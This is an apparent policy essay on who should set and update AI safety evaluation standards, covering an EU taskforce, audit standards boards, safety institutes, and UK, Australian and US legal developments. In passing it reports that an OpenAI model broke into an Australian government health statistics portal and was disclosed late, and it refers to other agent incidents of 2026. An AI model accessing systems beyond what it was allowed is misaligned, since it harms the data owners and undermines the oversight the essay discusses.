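Paskov and colleagues proposed an EU taskforce in November 2024, while the chairs were still drafting the Code. The taskforce would publish standards for evaluating general-purpose models and update them regularly, for example every twelve months or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. It would also approve outside evaluators and audit evaluations, including the AI Office's own. The proposed taskforce is different from the Signatory Taskforce, in which companies discuss the Code with the regulator.

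The taskforce's place under the AI Act would determine who could join. If it belonged to the scientific panel, its members would have to be independent of AI companies. If it belonged to the Advisory Forum, which advises the Commission and the AI Board, industry experts could also join, and the taskforce would have a direct link to CEN, a permanent member of the forum. Placing it in the panel would make it more independent of companies but less independent of the regulator it would audit, the AI Office, which helps to run the panel's secretariat.

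Developers would commit to giving the taskforce a version of the model without safeguards, the ability to fine-tune it, and information about its training data. They would also disclose how many days and working hours they spent on each evaluation, which would help the taskforce interpret low scores.

Paskov and colleagues do not say who would pay, but they cite the EU's 2022 code on disinformation as a precedent. In that code, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others committed to helping fund an independent body that vets researchers. Voluntary company funding would bring back the problem that funders can leave. Paskov and colleagues also warn that below-industry salaries could make hiring difficult and that heavy rules could discourage new evaluators.

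The second proposal borrows from accounting. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) calls for a permanent board that sets standards for AI audits. Because a finished model doesn't reveal everything about how its developer made it, auditors would also examine the training data, unfinished versions of the model, monitoring after release and the company's management, and could survey employees about safety. They would report a dangerous fault even if the company had already fixed it, because outsiders would otherwise not learn that the company had built an unsafe system. Any confidentiality agreement would be public, so that readers would know what the auditors might have had to leave out.

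Manheim and colleagues leave the board's structure and funding to a coalition of developers, auditors, regulators and international agencies. They are inconsistent about the board's power. In one passage, audits only establish facts, and lawmakers decide what to require. In another, standard-setters define tests that a model must pass before development or release can continue. Accounting works more like the first version. As they point out, an audit can find that a company owes more than it owns without the company "failing" the audit. FASB, the American accounting board, sets rules for how companies report their debts but doesn't limit how much they may borrow.

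*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) describes three ways existing AI safety institutes could work on standards.

| Model | Who takes part | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded governments | Institutes of the ten countries and the EU that signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds |
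| United States and China | The American institute and a Chinese counterpart, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| Global | National standards bodies in the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, with institutes as advisers | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability |

The ratings are Fort's own judgements. Based on them, Fort assigns safety thresholds to the group with the least legitimacy, which is awkward because thresholds probably need public consent more than any other standard. Fort reasons that like-minded countries have a similar appetite for risk and could agree quickly, but a pandemic would also harm people in countries that had no say. Fort assigns interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, to the slowest group, although NIST, in a list Fort cites, includes it among the topics that need more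 basic research first.

The first model would also require governments to give most institutes a new mandate and more staff. Britain and Canada are trying something similar on a small scale. Under their October 2026 partnership, they will look for topics suited to common international security standards, according to the Cabinet Office.

| | EU taskforce | Audit standards board | Safety institutes |
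|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Independent experts; industry only under the Advisory Forum | Undecided | Institute staff, or the national bodies they advise |
| Money | Not specified | Not specified | Governments; ISO and IEC also sell standards |
| Evidence | Valid, reproducible tests with deep access to models | Tests and records of the whole development process | The institutes' research and evaluations |
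| Decisions | Its own procedures, to avoid slow consensus | No voting rule; general principles with adaptable rules | Agreement between institutes, or ISO and IEC's procedures |
| Force | The AI Office's powers under the AI Act | Contracts, or adoption by regulators | National laws that refer to the standard |

### Where the biology question stalls

Suppose each body has to decide how much a model may help novices in biology before its developer must add safeguards.

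The EU taskforce would make the most progress on the measurement. It could specify the number of participants, check that the task can detect uplift, and use its access to the unrestricted model. It could not settle the limit, because a group of researchers has no mandate to decide how much risk Europeans should accept. If it proposed a limit of 5 points anyway, a developer that stayed below it would gain no presumption of conformity. The AI Office could still treat the taskforce's method as the state of the art and ask developers why they had used a weaker one.

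The audit board would stall earlier, because it could not examine a model unless the developer volunteered access or a law required it. With access, its auditors might report that a model raised novices' success by 8 points, with a range from 2 to 14. Under the accounting model, their work would end with that report. If no regulator had set a limit, the developer could publish the report and release the model unchanged.

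The like-minded institutes could share the work of a large trial. If six took part, each would have to recruit 180 of the roughly 1,080 people needed for a precise result. Eleven governments, each answering to different voters, would then have to agree on a limit. American and Chinese institutes might not get as far as a trial, since they would have to show each other tests for dangerous biology. They could more easily agree on whom to call after an incident. The global committee could define "novice" and "uplift", but most of its members lack the expertise to judge a trial.

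Even with enough access and expertise, none of these bodies has clear authority to set the limit. Legislators could divide the clause so that an elected government sets the limit and a permanent body maintains the test. The test could then change without a new law, but changing the test can change the effect of the limit. Suppose the limit is 5 points, and a model scores 4 on the old test but 7 on a new one with an easier task. The model is now above the limit, although neither the model nor the law has changed. So the body would have to run both tests on the same models for a while and ask the government to confirm or adjust the limit.

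### Legal backing outside the EU

The British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee recommended a similar division on 18 November 2026. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) argues that the government must decide what risk is acceptable, because it is accountable to Parliament. The AI Security Institute would supply evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the rules. The regulator could demand independent checks of developers' claims, pause risky training and prohibit a release, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The committee had heard that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they meet them. Its recommendations don't bind the government, and the institute still depends on developers' voluntary cooperation for access.

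Australia's government has gone further and promised a law. On 10 November 2026, it announced six duties for "frontier AI" companies, which the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) summarises. Companies would have to:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks;
- allow independent evaluation of their models;
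- notify the government of incidents rapidly;
- maintain and publish a safety and security framework;
- respond to updated standards and rules.

The announcement followed an OpenAI model's break-in to a government health statistics portal in June. OpenAI told the government only in September, through a message to a general inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026).

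A new regulator would enforce the Australian duties, with "significant penalties", and the country's AI Safety Institute would provide technical expertise. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI* describes a unit, set up in July 2026, that coordinates the design of the standards across government. Officials are therefore leading the work, unlike in the EU, where independent experts wrote the Code and standards committees draft the rest. The government has not yet said which companies the law will cover, what counts as a serious risk or what "rapidly" means, and whoever decides those details will have most of the influence.

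It is also unclear who would evaluate the models. Officials said the institute would do it, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee has since recommended evaluators with "employee-like access" inside the companies. Companies that train models abroad could meet the requirement through the international network of institutes. Australia would then not have to repeat every test, but it would have to trust its partners' methods, which gave noticeably different scores in the network's first pilot. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the qualified evaluators would come from.

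California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general authorise private organisations to certify developers. These organisations would have written their own criteria, subject to the attorney general's approval of their plans. Certified developers would have gained a defence in some lawsuits, which would have given them a reason to seek certification without the state ordering them to. But if developers could choose among several certifiers, a lenient one might attract more customers, so the attorney general would have had to check the certifiers' criteria closely.

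Illinois's law requires AI audits, and California's register of auditors tells companies whom they can hire. Auditors also need criteria, which a register can't supply. The voluntary accord that President Trump and six technology executives signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 covers internal controls and an outside auditor, among other things. It is not legally enforceable, so a company could dismiss its auditor after an unwelcome finding.

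If a law or accord doesn't specify the audit criteria, auditors will probably use existing ones, such as the company's own safety framework or an industry specification. If the framework allows 25 points of uplift and the company measures 20, the audit will find that the company complied with its framework, even if a government would have set the limit at 5. Industry specifications raise a different problem. The Appia Foundation, for example, is writing criteria for assessors, so its members could end up defining what a legally required audit checks, even though no legislature asked them to. A legislature can prevent this if the law that requires the audit also names the body that writes the criteria.

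### How quickly a limit goes out of date

These criteria will also need revision. If some measure of capability doubles at a steady rate, it grows over time by a factor of:

growth = 2^(months elapsed / months per doubling)

With a doubling every four months, two years contain six doublings and three years contain nine.

| Time between updates | Example | Growth in the measure |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | The EU taskforce's proposed update | 8-fold |
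| 24 months | A two-year review | 64-fold |
| 36 months | A two-year review followed by a year of drafting | 512-fold |
| 41 months | From the first AI Act standards request to the first citation | About 1,200-fold |
| 60 months | ISO's usual revision interval | About 33,000-fold |

Fort notes that ISO committees can choose to start a revision earlier. The Code has no fixed review interval. A review two years after its publication would begin in July 2027, and the new text would arrive later still.

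A 64-fold rise in a model's time horizon on METR's software tasks doesn't make the model 64 times as dangerous. It might help a novice in biology only slightly more, for example. The rate of growth could also change. If the time horizon doubled every eight months, it would grow only 8-fold in two years.

Even so, a test can become useless well before its review. Suppose the best model's time horizon is one hour when drafters choose a set of tasks, and the longest task takes a skilled person 16 hours. After four doublings, or 16 months, the best model would succeed about half the time on the longest tasks, and the test could no longer measure how far the model's abilities extended beyond them.

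Drafters can also use the formula in reverse:

longest interval = months per doubling × log₂(largest acceptable growth)

If fourfold growth between updates is acceptable, updates can be eight months apart, which is two doublings of four months each. The chairs took about nine months to write the Code, so a complete redraft would take longer than that. Only smaller amendments could keep up, such as replacing a set of tasks and leaving the rest of the text alone.

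Frequent changes also create problems for developers. A developer may spend six months on an uplift study and needs to know that the result will still count when the study ends. A standard could let developers finish a study under the version in force when they registered it, unless the standards body had found a dangerous fault in that version.

### Early reviews, expiry dates and interim texts

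Some changes can't wait for the next scheduled review. Manheim and colleagues give the example of AutoGPT, software from 2023 that used several copies of a language model to carry out multi-step plans. It changed the risk without a new model, and auditors who had examined the model only as a text generator would not have tested for this use. A standard could therefore require an early review after a serious incident, when new software gives existing models new abilities, or when the best models score above 90% on a required test.

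If the triggers are automatic, a review can start without anyone admitting that a rule has failed. But a body that takes six months per review and faces a new trigger every three months would fall two reviews further behind each year. Each trigger should therefore reopen only the clause it concerns.

Incident triggers also depend on companies reporting incidents, and a company may hesitate if its report could lead to a fine. The Australian committee recommended barring regulators from using information in certain required reports to impose penalties. Regulators could still penalise a company based on their own independent investigations. This protection would make companies more willing to report, though regulators might struggle to prove from other sources something the company had already told them. The government's announcement did not mention the protection, but the government has accepted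 a separate recommendation to explore something similar.

The agent incidents of 2026 test whether any process revises its rules in response. So far, Australia has announced new duties. The AI Office has questioned the companies involved but has not publicly changed the Code.

An expiry date forces a decision even if nobody asks for a review. ISO's Publicly Available Specifications, for example, normally last three years and can be extended once. The drafters of a safety limit also have to decide what happens if it expires before a replacement is ready. If the limit lapses, a developer that dislikes it gains by delaying the new text. If a stricter limit takes effect instead, the developer has a reason to help finish the work, but the developer's critics may prefer delay. Keeping the old limit for six months, with a public explanation of why the replacement is late, would give neither side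 much to gain from delay.

Interim specifications can serve until a formal committee finishes its standard. A public institute could publish a test method for one year, collect results from several laboratories and give both to the committee. In the EU, the Commission could use its power to issue common rules for general-purpose models to give such a text legal force if the AI Office found the Code inadequate. A temporary text could become permanent because everyone has built their tests around it. An expiry date would also help here.

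### Why procedural duties age more slowly

The timing problem applies less to duties about how a company works. Rules that developers must report a serious incident within five days, or have someone outside the company check their tests, don't need rewriting just because models have improved 64-fold. Most of Australia's six duties are of this kind. Manheim and colleagues add that a numerical limit can become a target. If reducing a risk costs money, companies have a reason to stop just below the permitted maximum. A principle such as openness about safety measures leaves room for better methods that nobody had thought of when the rule was written.

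Limits on capability go out of date much faster than limits on risk. A limit of 5 points of uplift reflects how much added risk people accept, which doesn't change as models improve, although the test behind it will need updating. By contrast, a law might require stricter security for models with a time horizon above 24 hours, at a time when the best models reach three. The best models would reach 24 hours within a year and 192 within two. By then the law would cover many models, not just the most capable. It might impose unnecessary duties, but it would still cover any dangerous model.

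A test of safeguards can fail in the more dangerous direction, by becoming too lenient. If it gives attackers ten hours and the software available in 2026, a developer could keep passing it even after real attackers' tools have improved enough to defeat the safeguards.

Procedural duties also become outdated, because they rely on definitions. Older reporting rules typically cover conventional data breaches, but Piper Alderman expects Australia's reportable incidents to go beyond these. A duty to test a model before release does not address harm during training, so the British committee wants safeguards to apply during development too. A company can also follow every procedure, document a serious danger and release the model anyway, unless a limit or a regulator stops it.

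Vague wording lasts longest, but it leaves the decision to whoever applies it. One auditor might consider two days of elicitation "adequate" while another would require two months. Manheim and colleagues accept that a standard needs some rules and minimum requirements alongside its principles. A long-lasting clause could require developers to match the effort of a capable attacker. The permanent body would then specify the necessary hours, tools and number of attempts in a short annex that it updates every few months.
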